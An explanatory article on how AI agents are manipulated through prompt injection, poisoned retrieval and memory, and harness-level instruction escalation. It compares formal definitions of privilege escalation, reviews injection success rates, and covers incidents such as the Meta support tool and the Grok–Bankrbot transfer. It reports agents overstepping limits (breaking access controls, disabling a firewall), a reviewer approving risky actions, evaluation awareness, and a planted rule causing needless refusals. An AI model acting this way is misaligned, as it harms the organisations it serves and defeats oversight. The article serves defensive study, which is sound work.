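# Manipulated AI agents: privilege escalation, malware disguised as tools, and database tampering

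## How an AI agent can be manipulated, and what it can then do

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act outside the conversation, such as by sending e-mail, changing a database, running code or paying a bill. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: taking in information from its surroundings, keeping track of what has happened over many turns, planning and carrying out steps toward a goal, and changing its environment through tools or messages to other agents. The last ability causes most of the security problems. A stranger's message that misleads a chatbot usually leads to a bad answer, but an agent can act on the same message with whatever access its owner has given it.

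Businesses now use AI agents to handle inboxes, code repositories and accounts, where much of the text comes from people outside the company. An attacker who manipulates an agent through that text may use its permissions without authorization, plant malware disguised as a useful tool, or alter records, especially those that determine where money goes.

### From text to action

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent reads e-mail from suppliers, edits the table that holds their bank account numbers, schedules payments, and can install add-ons when it lacks an ability. It receives an e-mail about an invoice for 12,400 euros that is real and due. The sender says the supplier has changed banks and asks the agent to replace the account number on file.

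The software around the model combines the company's standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools and the e-mail into one long text. The model reads this text and produces more text, part of which may be a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and argument values. Here, the call names the supplier-update tool and gives a supplier number and a new account number. The model cannot access the database directly, so the surrounding software reads the request, attaches a credential (a key or token that proves who is acting and what they may do) and sends it on. The database returns a result, the software adds it to the text, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

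The agent uses its own credential or that of the employee it works for, so the database receives a valid request from an account with permission to make it. Nothing in the request shows that a stranger's e-mail prompted it.

### Instructions and data in one channel

The model also has no reliable way to separate the e-mail from its instructions. The software labels the parts of the text, and developers train models to prioritize the company's instructions over whatever a tool returns. This training produces a strong tendency, but the software doesn't enforce that priority.

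Databases once had a similar problem, known as SQL injection. Early web applications pasted a visitor's input straight into a database command, so a visitor could type a piece of a command and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this with prepared statements, which send the command and the visitor's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) places the language-model version in the same family of weaknesses. The same fix is hard to apply to language models, because a manager's order and a supplier's request are both sentences in ordinary language, and the agent has to use what the supplier wrote to do its job.

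Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker places it in content the agent will read later, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the person the agent works for may never see it. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated indirect injection on OpenClaw, an agent that takes orders through instant messages and can administer the machine it runs on. They put an instruction in a web page, and when the agent retrieved the page for an ordinary request, it produced the attacker's text instead of answering the user. Commercial products have had the same weakness. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot allowed an outsider to extract data without the victim clicking anything.

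The payables e-mail is harder to catch than most demonstrated attacks because it need not contain anything hidden. Suppliers do change banks and write to announce it, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrasing has little to find. The sender has no authority to order the change, but the text doesn't show that. Chu's survey of 116 papers traces every attack it found on agents' tools to this kind of misplaced trust in who is giving the orders. No second reader checked Chu's classification of the papers, so "every" deserves some caution, but the diagnosis fits the payables case well.

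### Authority, and the deputy that misuses it

The e-mail gets past two security checks, authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization decides whether that principal (the person, organization or agent that holds the permissions) may take the requested action. When the payables agent updates the supplier table, the database correctly authenticates the agent and authorizes the update, but the money still goes to a thief.

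Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. The principle was meant to limit the damage from an accident or an error, and it works equally well against manipulation. The payables agent needs to read the supplier table every day, but it needs to write to it only when a supplier's details change, which is rare. The principle is awkward to apply to agents because nobody can say in advance which tool the next e-mail will legitimately require, and it is easier to grant every permission at the outset.

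Even a program with well-chosen permissions can misuse them on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

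A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's compiler acted for both its operator and its user, and the operating system could not tell which of them it was opening the file for. Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler permission for the file along with its name, which a user without permission could not do. The payables agent is in the same position as the compiler, but a user could mislead the compiler only through a file name, whereas any sentence that reaches the agent might mislead it.

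### The two attackers

Agents also take in text and code through connected tools. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, is an open standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. A server that follows it provides a list of tools with plain-language descriptions, and the model chooses among them based on those descriptions. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent how to do a task. People and agents install skills from registries, which are public sites where anyone can publish, even anonymously.

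Deng and colleagues describe an attacker for each of these routes. The external content attacker has no login or other access to the system and can act only through material the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or a tool's response. The supply chain attacker distributes a malicious plugin or compromises a repository to run code where the agent runs. For the payables agent, the first is someone who can email it, and the second is someone who can publish a skill that it installs. The paper assumes that neither can alter the model's weights, break encryption or take over the operating system by other means. These assumptions are modest, and the first attacker needs only to know a supplier's address and send a message, which is free. Deng and colleagues also consider a malicious customer who shares a system with others and tries to break out of the space allotted to them, which is more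 a problem for whoever hosts the agent.

An agent can cause damage without an attacker. In one of their cases, a user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check, and the agent changed the firewall and stopped services, in steps that each looked reasonable, until the machine was unreachable. Limiting what an agent can do also helps prevent this kind of damage, but limiting what it reads does not.

### What one e-mail can lead to

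The sender of the payables e-mail cannot edit the supplier table. If the agent makes the edit at the sender's request, the sender has used the agent's authority, just as the compiler's user used the compiler's. The agent could also go beyond its own authority. Suppose the company limits the agent to payments of 10,000 euros and requires an employee to approve anything larger, and the invoice exceeds that limit. If a persuasive e-mail leads the agent to try to complete the payment anyway, it might use a manager's login that someone left in a shared folder, or pass the job to another agent with a higher limit. Privilege escalation is, roughly, an action beyond the authority it should rest on. Using the manager's login is privilege escalation under any definition, but whether the edit to the supplier table also counts depends on the exact definition.

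The e-mail could also lead the agent to install malware. The sender might write that the new bank details are in a protected document, and that opening it takes a particular skill from a public registry. The agent has permission to install the skill and does so. The skill may even open the document as promised, but its code also runs on the agent's machine, where it can reach files and credentials. The attacker then no longer needs to persuade a model. Screening the e-mail more carefully would not reveal what the skill's code does. Chu argues more generally that a control in one layer of an agent's architecture cannot detect an attack confined to another.

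The agent can alter the record without malware or a second login. It replaces the account number, and on the due date the company pays 12,400 euros to the attacker. The later checks all pass, because the invoice is genuine, the amount matches and the payment goes to the account on file. The ledger shows the bill as paid. Payments for later invoices from the same supplier also go to the attacker, perhaps for weeks, until the supplier calls to ask where the money is.

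The harm can come long after the message. Deng and colleagues planted a made-up rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. In the payables case, the planted memory could be a note that a colleague has already verified the supplier's new account. The note would stay in memory until the next invoice arrived, by which time the e-mail might be gone.

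### How often models still follow planted instructions

Developers test for this before they release a model, and publish some of the results in a system card that accompanies it. Attack success rates have become low in some settings. Digital Applied (2026) summarized Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, which covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's behavior. According to that summary, these attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time on coding tasks, against 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, in a test that allowed 200 attempts at each scenario. Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and Anthropic has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2.

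In October 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Sol model a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, as Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Those scores imply failure rates of about one in 10,000 and one in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6, with low failure rates in chat and higher ones when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. If real attacks resembled the test's, about three in a hundred hostile e-mails would steer the payables agent's model. The score measures only the model's resistance, and a company's other controls might still stop the payment.

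Such averages can mislead, because success rates depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. If every attempt had carried an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The slower rise suggests that the scenarios differed a good deal, with some attacks succeeding on the first attempt and about a fifth of scenarios resisting all 200. An attacker with an e-mail account can keep trying, so the rate after many attempts is the more useful one for a company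 to ask about.

A very low attack success rate may also mean that the test was easy. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and counts an attack as successful if it results in harm such as data theft, ransomware or unauthorized changes to a system. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in finding vulnerabilities, but one working attack is enough to show that the model was not immune despite attack success rates of zero on other benchmarks.

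Models may also behave differently under test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, apart from its twin, Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic says this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that resists injection partly because the e-mail looks like a test might do worse against a real attack. Outside testing does not solve this problem, but it makes developers' numbers easier to check. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also tests models privately for the labs, opened a public tracker that includes a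 benchmark for indirect injection.

More training against known attacks does not always help, either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, who ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained it on what each tool found. One tool had collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tested both retrained models against three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective attack succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other. The 40 tasks were known weak spots, so these rates overstate ordinary risk, but the larger collection gave worse protection in three of the four setups tested. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools rewording the same few tricks.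 They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check before each action whether it served the user's request. Standard attacks on the retrained models succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

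## How a manipulated agent gains privileges it should not have

An attack success rate measures how often a model obeys planted text, but not whether the resulting action went beyond anyone's authority, which is what privilege escalation means. The term is easy to apply on a shared computer, where the operating system keeps a list of what each account may do. A user escalates by reaching another user's files (horizontal escalation) or by gaining an administrator's rights (vertical escalation). An agent that replaces a supplier's bank account number at a stranger's request does neither, because its own account may edit the table. Two papers from 2026 therefore use a standard other than the agent's own permissions to judge its actions, and their standards give different results in some ordinary cases.

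### Actions the task did not need

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, compare what an agent does with what its user asked for. Let $q$ be the user's request and $T_q$ the smallest set of actions that would fulfill it. An action is a tool call or a message to another agent, and its argument values are part of it, so paying 12,400 euros into one account and paying the same sum into another are different actions. While the system works on $q$ it passes through states $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$. In each state $S_i$, every agent $a$ issues a set of actions $T_a$ (possibly an empty one), and $\mathcal{T}_i$ collects those sets. Privilege escalation occurs if

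$$\exists S_i,\ a,\ \tau_a \in T_a \in \mathcal{T}_i : \tau_a \notin T_q$$

Privilege escalation occurs when an agent issues an action $\tau_a$ that the request did not require. This definition applies the principle of least privilege to a single request instead of a whole job.

Suppose an employee tells the payables agent to pay the invoices due this week. The minimal set contains reading the invoices, looking up the accounts on file and scheduling the payments. Replacing an account number is not in the set, so the edit is an escalation even though the agent has permission to make it. Now suppose the employee instead asked the agent to work through the supplier inbox and record any changed details. Some edits to the table now belong in the set, but this one does only if the new account really is the supplier's, which nobody at the company knows yet.

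Ji and colleagues acknowledge that $T_q$ is often unknown in advance. They describe it as the product of an oracle, an imagined judge who knows exactly what the task needs. The definition works well for describing an attack afterward, but software can't check an action directly against a set that nobody has written down. Their defense approximates the set with rules about which information may flow into which tools.

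### Influence without permission

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, set aside what the task needed and look at who had a hand in the action. Let $e$ be an execution, meaning the sequence of reads, model calls and actions, and let $t$ be the moment the software sends off action $a$. $I_{sem}(e,a)$ is the set of principals whose information influenced the action. $P_t(u,a)$ is true if the organization's access-control system allows principal $u$ to perform $a$ at that moment. The action escalates privilege if and only if

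$$\exists u \in I_{sem}(e,a) : \neg P_t(u,a)$$

Privilege escalation occurs if even one contributor that influences an agent's action lacks permission for it. Influence includes supplying a value, such as an account number, and steering the model toward a particular tool, recipient or next step.

The sender of the payables e-mail influenced the edit but has no permission to edit the supplier table, so the edit is an escalation whatever the employee asked for. Nobody has to find out whose account it is to classify the edit. If the agent pays the invoice with a manager's login, that is also an escalation, because the sender could not have made the payment.

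This simplicity causes a problem when the supplier is honest. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, and the employee asked the agent to record such changes. The edit is then exactly what the task required, so it is not escalation under the minimal-set definition. It is still escalation under the influence definition, because the supplier is not allowed to edit the company's table. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a similar example, in which Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status described in Ben's report. Ben supplied only a value, but the update is allowed only if Ben also has permission to make it.

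Taken literally, the definition makes even an ordinary invoice payment an escalation, because the supplier set the amount and companies don't let suppliers schedule payments from their bank accounts. The company would have to explicitly give suppliers some permission, perhaps to trigger payments against an approved order, before the payables agent could pay invoices. The paper acknowledges that its rule can refuse legitimate tasks and makes no claim about how useful an agent would remain.

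The definitions also disagree about a dishonest insider. Suppose a clerk who may schedule payments hides an instruction in a shared document. A colleague's agent reads the document for an unrelated task and schedules a payment to the clerk's friend. The colleague did not ask for the payment, so it lies outside the minimal set. But the clerk and the colleague may both schedule payments, so no one without permission influenced it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept this result. They aim to stop escalation, not all hostile influence, and an attacker may use authority it already holds. In their model, a permission covers a kind of action but not its amount or recipient. Separate rules have to deal with those.

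Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition is about real influence, but software can only check records of it. If a colleague pastes the thief's e-mail into a note and the system lists only the colleague as author, the record omits the thief. They therefore require every derived document to keep its sources' authors on record, a condition they call no-laundering. Even with this condition, an attacker who controls a mail gateway could change what the agent does without writing anything it reads, by holding back the supplier's warning about a fraud and delivering everything else unchanged.

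### Five routes

Ji and colleagues identify possible attack routes by examining every kind of event in their model. An agent receives text in three of these (a user's request, a tool's result and a passage retrieved from a database) and acts in the other two (sending a message to another agent and calling a tool). An attacker may be able to corrupt any of them. To test existing defenses, the researchers simulated a smart home in which an agent reads messages and controls the front door. The owner may open the door, but a guest may not.

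The most direct route is a hostile user, such as a guest who types an order to the assistant they share with the owner. The researchers tested this against SecAlign, a method that fine-tunes a model to resist injected instructions, by placing a guest's order in the same context as a harmless request from the owner. They report that the attack remained highly feasible but don't give a success rate. In accounts payable, the equivalent user is an employee who may ask the agent questions but may not make payments.

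The invoice e-mail arrives by the second route, a poisoned tool result. For this route, the smart-home test involved CaMeL, a defense that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the owner's request before any outside text can affect it. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. The agent made the planned calls, but the ID in the message was the attacker's, so the attacker got access. The payables fraud works the same way, with the agent calling the right tool with a wrong value. The minimal-set definition has to include argument values because this agent's behavior would otherwise count as correct.

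Poisoned retrieval appears to be more effective than a poisoned tool result. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up passages in a document store and add them to their context. Ji and colleagues took attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, which counts an attack as successful if the agent makes the harmful tool call, and delivered them through retrieved documents instead of tool results. Against an agent with no added defense, the success rate rose from 7.19% to 49.67% for attacks causing financial harm and from 21.76% to 80.00% for those causing physical harm, such as unlocking a door. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Models may treat retrieved passages as background provided by their own system, but the experiment can't show that. IsolateGPT, a defense that keeps each tool in its own compartment under a planning model, stopped all the tool-result attacks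 in this benchmark. However, when the poisoned document reached the planner, between 43% and 55% of the attacks succeeded, and IsolateGPT did no better than the unprotected agent against financial harm.

Messages from other agents can turn the recipient into a confused deputy. In the researchers' example, a user installs a web-search agent from a third-party source, and the agent's hidden instructions make it ask the other agents in the house to unlock the front door whenever the user searches for something. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent does and complies. The attack worked in AIOS-AutoGen, where an agent's messages go to every other agent, and in a framework where agents message one another individually. It also worked when an honest search agent read a poisoned web page. The researchers reported no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the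 attack is possible but little about how often it would work. A company has the same vulnerability if it splits its payables work between an agent that reads the inbox and one that makes payments. Agents can also persuade one another to install malware.

In the fifth route, an untrusted agent misuses its own tools. If the user had given the search agent access to the lock during installation, the agent could have opened the door itself.

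The derivation covers every event in the model, but the model assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, so it does not cover malicious tools. It also treats an agent's context as a single pool of text, without marking how much the agent should trust each passage. Real agents do mark this, and attackers can exploit the marking.

### Text that rises inside the agent's own software

The labels that developers train models to respect form a ranking. The company's standing instructions, at the system level, outrank the user's requests, and those outrank whatever tools return. The software that assigns the labels is often called the harness. Harnesses rebuild the context often, and a passage's label can change when they do. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call the result instruction privilege escalation. If $P(c)$ is the level at which a passage $c$ first enters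 the agent, and $P_{har}^{(k)}(c)$ is the level the harness gives it after the $k$-th rebuild, escalation means

$$P_{har}^{(k)}(c) > P(c), \qquad \text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system}$$

Text can gain authority it should not have through ordinary features of the harness. For example, a main agent reads a file and hands one of the steps described there to a subagent, a second copy of the model with a fresh context. The harness puts the task where a user's message would go, so text from the file now looks like an order from the user. The same can happen with a goal that the harness repeats to the model until the work is done, or with a task scheduled for later. Installing a custom subagent can raise the text even higher, to the system level.

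Unlike in the other two definitions, privilege here means the weight the model gives a text. That weight rises without any change in permissions or any new login. He and colleagues count the rise itself as escalation, even if it causes no harm. Harm occurs when the model acts on the text, and by then the user appears to have requested the action.

In one pair of runs, the researchers gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a project containing a server program that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The program's code was in plain view. The main agent, running GPT-5.5, read an instruction in the project to start the server, inspected the program and refused. When the main agent passed the job to a subagent running the same model, the subagent started the server. The researchers then switched on automatic review, in which another model approves or blocks risky actions. The reviewer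 rated the action high-risk but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action."

The full experiment covered six coding-agent programs and 13 objectives, among them stealing a service key, deleting an application's database and opening the machine to remote control. In each case a user asked the agent to set up a harmless to-do application from a project whose files the attacker controlled. For comparison, the researchers first tried three known injection techniques that leave the text at the tool level, with ten attempts for each. These are the results with no reviewer:

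| Program and model | Objectives reached by the best ordinary injection | Objectives reached after the text rose to user level | Share of individual attempts that succeeded in the user-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
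| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

An objective counts as reached if at least one of up to ten attempts succeeded. This standard favors the attacker, so the last column better reflects the risk in any one session. Automatic review, available in three of the programs, blocked every ordinary injection but prevented none of the 13 objectives once the injected text had gained higher privileges. On Claude Code, the share of successful attempts was no lower with the reviewer (37.1%) than without it. Most attacks that failed did so earlier, when the main agent didn't hand over the task. Once it had, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on average.

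Attacks through stored goals and scheduled tasks also achieved all 13 objectives in each of the four combinations tested. Attacks through system-level text succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and setup when the planted instructions stated the harmful aim openly, and Claude Code carried out none of these attacks. A variant that left the aim unstated succeeded in all 117.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, but better training against injection is unlikely to solve this problem alone, because the subagent behaved as its developers intended when it gave priority to a message wrongly labeled as the user's. In the payables office, the main agent might read the e-mail and ask a subagent to update the supplier's record. The subagent would see an ordinary request from its user, with no sign that the idea came from outside. The thief still influenced the edit, so it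 is an escalation by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition, but a system that based its records on the harness's labels would attribute the edit only to the employee.

### Meta's support assistant

In 2026 strangers used High Touch Support, an AI support tool at Meta, to take over Instagram accounts. The tool helped people who had lost access to their accounts and could send them password reset links. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the takeovers to a bug in a separate piece of code, which failed to check that the e-mail address a person gave matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent reset links to strangers, who could log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

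The method was public by the end of May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Telegram channels were sharing instructions, and that the assistant would add a new e-mail address to an existing account as part of the reset. That weekend, pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the U.S. Space Force. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225 and date the breach to April 17, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31. The true number may be lower, since SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* explains that Meta's count may include people who were recovering their own accounts.

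Meta's letter says the tool "functioned as intended," and by Meta's description nobody had to trick the model with hidden text. The assistant could start a reset for any account, and the check that should have limited resets to the account's owner did not work. This made the assistant a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler.

The case also exposes a gap in the minimal-set definition. If $q$ is the stranger's own request, sending the link is exactly what it needs, so there is no escalation under this definition. The influence definition does better, since the stranger has no permission to reset someone else's password. But it only works if the company's permissions specify whose password each user may reset. If they allow users to reset passwords without specifying whose, the stranger's reset does not count as escalation.

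### The Grok and Bankrbot transfer

In May 2026 an attacker got one AI agent to send a payment order to another. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. Bankrbot, an agent from the company Bankr, carries out cryptocurrency transfers that people order in posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered that wallet and that whoever controlled the X account controlled the money.

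The attack had two stages. In the first, a digital membership token in Grok's wallet expanded the range of transfers the wallet could make. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the token as a gift that unlocked the transfer tools.

The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, which treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. The tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The exact wording of the attack is uncertain because the original post had disappeared, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relied on other people's posts.

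Reports also differ on the token. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a Russian-language account, reports that the attacker discovered the wallet already held it. If so, the extra permissions were already in place when the attacker found them. The article also says that Bankr used to block commands in Grok's replies but had not carried the block over to its latest agent. Bankr restored the block afterward and said that 80% of the money had come back.

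The transfer happened through messages between agents, and it shows how much the influence definition depends on good records. The attacker had no right to move Grok's money but clearly influenced the transfer. The order came from Grok's account, which did have that right, so a system that recorded only the author of the last message would have found nothing wrong.

### Agents that escalate without an attacker

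*Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a March 2026 study by the security company Irregular, tested agents in a simulated corporate network. In one scenario with no attacker, agents whose instructions urged them to work around obstacles broke through a document system's access controls to answer an ordinary question. This result contradicts Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents escalate their privileges only when hostile input prompts them.

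The minimal-set definition covers such behavior because the request did not require breaking in, and only the added assumption excludes it. The influence definition makes no assumption about how the model behaves, but it can miss an agent that does damage on its own initiative while working for someone with broad permissions. In the OpenClaw firewall case, for example, the request came only from a user who was presumably entitled to make such changes.

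## Giving agents their own identity and narrower credentials

An agent's tool calls can do only what their credential allows, whether an attacker is steering the agent or it has gone wrong on its own. The company chooses the credential in advance, and its limits hold however easily the model is fooled. The agent can use the login of the employee it works for, share a service account, or have its own identity and act on the employee's behalf.

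### Whose name is on the request

The simplest arrangement is to let the payables agent use an employee's login. The agent can then do anything the employee can, including tasks unrelated to invoices, and the database log shows only the employee. A system that receives the agent's request cannot tell the agent from the employee. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this impersonation in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard for exchanging one credential for another.

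Microsoft 365 Copilot works with its user's permissions, and in December 2026 Cato AI Labs described three flaws that let an outsider exploit those permissions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could e-mail an employee and wait for Copilot to process the message during an ordinary request. Copilot could then collect confidential material the employee had access to and send it out. The attack worked without the employee's password, even if the employee never opened the e-mail. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and Cato knew of no customers who had been attacked.

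A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. It suits work that no specific person requested, such as a nightly report. But when a team shares one agent through a service account, the account needs every permission that anyone on the team needs. If one clerk handles German suppliers and another handles French ones, the agent can edit both sets for either clerk. The log records only the service account, not the person who made the request. Meta's support assistant had a similar problem because it could reset any account's password.

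An agent with its own identity presents a credential that identifies both itself and the employee. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. The database can check both identities, so the company can let the employee edit supplier records but let the agent only read them. The company can also shut off the agent without locking out the employee.

### A delegated token, step by step

Delegation usually relies on tokens, which are short digital documents that state whom they represent and what they permit. The issuer normally signs a token so that recipients can detect changes. OAuth is a family of standards that let a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password.

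Suppose Maria, a clerk, asks the payables agent to compare an invoice with the supplier table.

1. Maria signs in. The company's authorization server, the system that issues tokens, gives the agent's software a token that identifies her. The token can also state that this agent may act for her.
2. Before calling the database, the software sends the authorization server Maria's token and another that proves the agent's own identity. It specifies the system it wants to reach and what it wants to do there.
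3. The authorization server checks both tokens against the company's policy and issues a new one. This token lists Maria as the subject, the agent as the actor, the supplier database as the audience (the only system that should accept it) and reading suppliers as the scope. It also has an expiry time, which is 60 seconds after issue in one of the standard's examples and an hour in another.
4. The database checks the signature, audience, expiry time and scope, and then decides whether to answer.

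The agent's own token is optional under the standard. Without it, the result is impersonation again.

At each hand-over, the receiving service can exchange the token for a narrower one. If the database service needs to consult a separate bank-details service, it requests a token that works only there. The new token lists the database service as the current actor and the agent as an earlier one. But the standard lets the authorization server decide whether the new token is narrower, and a careless request can be broad, since a single request for read and write access at two services covers both kinds of access at both.

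The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so canceling Maria's token may not cancel the tokens issued from it. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Expiring tokens quickly limits the damage in both cases.

The list of earlier actors has limited security value because a system that receives the token must ignore them when it decides whether to allow the request. If an agent that reads the inbox passes a job to an agent that makes payments, the bank service can see this in the token but is not allowed to refuse the payment for that reason. If a thief's e-mail prompted the job, the thief does not appear in the list, because it records who passed on authority and not whose text influenced the request. A system therefore can't apply Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's influence definition using the token alone.

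### Standards in late 2026

Token exchange is a finished specification, but it was written for web services in general and does not cover everything agents need. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to show that an agent is acting for a person, or what type of entity the actor is. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, found no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors over several exchanges, and proposed six ways to do it. Both are drafts by individuals, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops OAuth, has not adopted either as a standard.

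The Model Context Protocol has more specific rules for connecting agents to tools. In the protocol's July 28, 2026 revision, *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, but when a server uses it over the web, the client must state which server each token is for. The server must not accept or pass along tokens meant for any other system. A calendar server therefore can't use an agent's token to get into the payroll server, provided the payroll server checks which server the token is for. According to the security requirements of the Model Context Protocol (2026), this binding also depends on an authorization server that supports it.

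Clients should request only the scopes they need. If a later call needs more, the server can refuse it and list the missing scopes. The client can then request a new token, and should include its earlier scopes so that it doesn't lose them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, describes this as support for long tasks that need more privileges along the way. This is convenient, but the agent accumulates permissions. A payables agent that needed to edit one supplier's record in the morning could still hold that permission when the thief's e-mail arrives in the afternoon. A separate short-lived token for the edit would be safer.

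NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper dated February 5, proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports over 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of the responses and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. Its project page still lists the work as soliciting comments, so companies have no finished NIST guidance to follow.

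### When the model chooses whose data to read

Scopes such as "read suppliers" don't specify whose suppliers the agent may read. Many companies keep the data of several customers or subsidiaries, called tenants, in the same tables, with a column that shows which tenant owns each row. A program requesting one tenant's data usually sends that tenant's identifier, and the server checks that the user may see that data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check fails when a language model supplies the identifier.

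In ordinary software, the identifier comes from program code, which an outsider can't change without breaking in. In an agent, the model writes it after reading everything in its context, possibly including a stranger's e-mail. The server can confirm that the user may see the requested tenant but not that the user's task involves it. Let $\mathcal{E}(p)$ be the set of tenants that the credential of principal $p$ covers, and $\text{Rows}(t)$ the rows belonging to tenant $t$. A successful injection can then reach

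$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

Suppose a group has 40 subsidiaries with 5,000 supplier rows each, and Maria works in a central office that serves all of them. When she asks the agent about an invoice to one subsidiary, it needs access to at most 5,000 rows. But an attacker can steer the agent into requesting the other subsidiaries' rows too, and the server approves each request because Maria's credential covers it. The attacker can therefore reach all 200,000 rows even though the server enforces her permissions correctly.

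Baig and colleagues call such an agent a stochastic deputy. It has more authority than the request needs, chooses which authority to use by a process that may make mistakes, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. Testing can't prove that it will always choose correctly, because passing any number of tests only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

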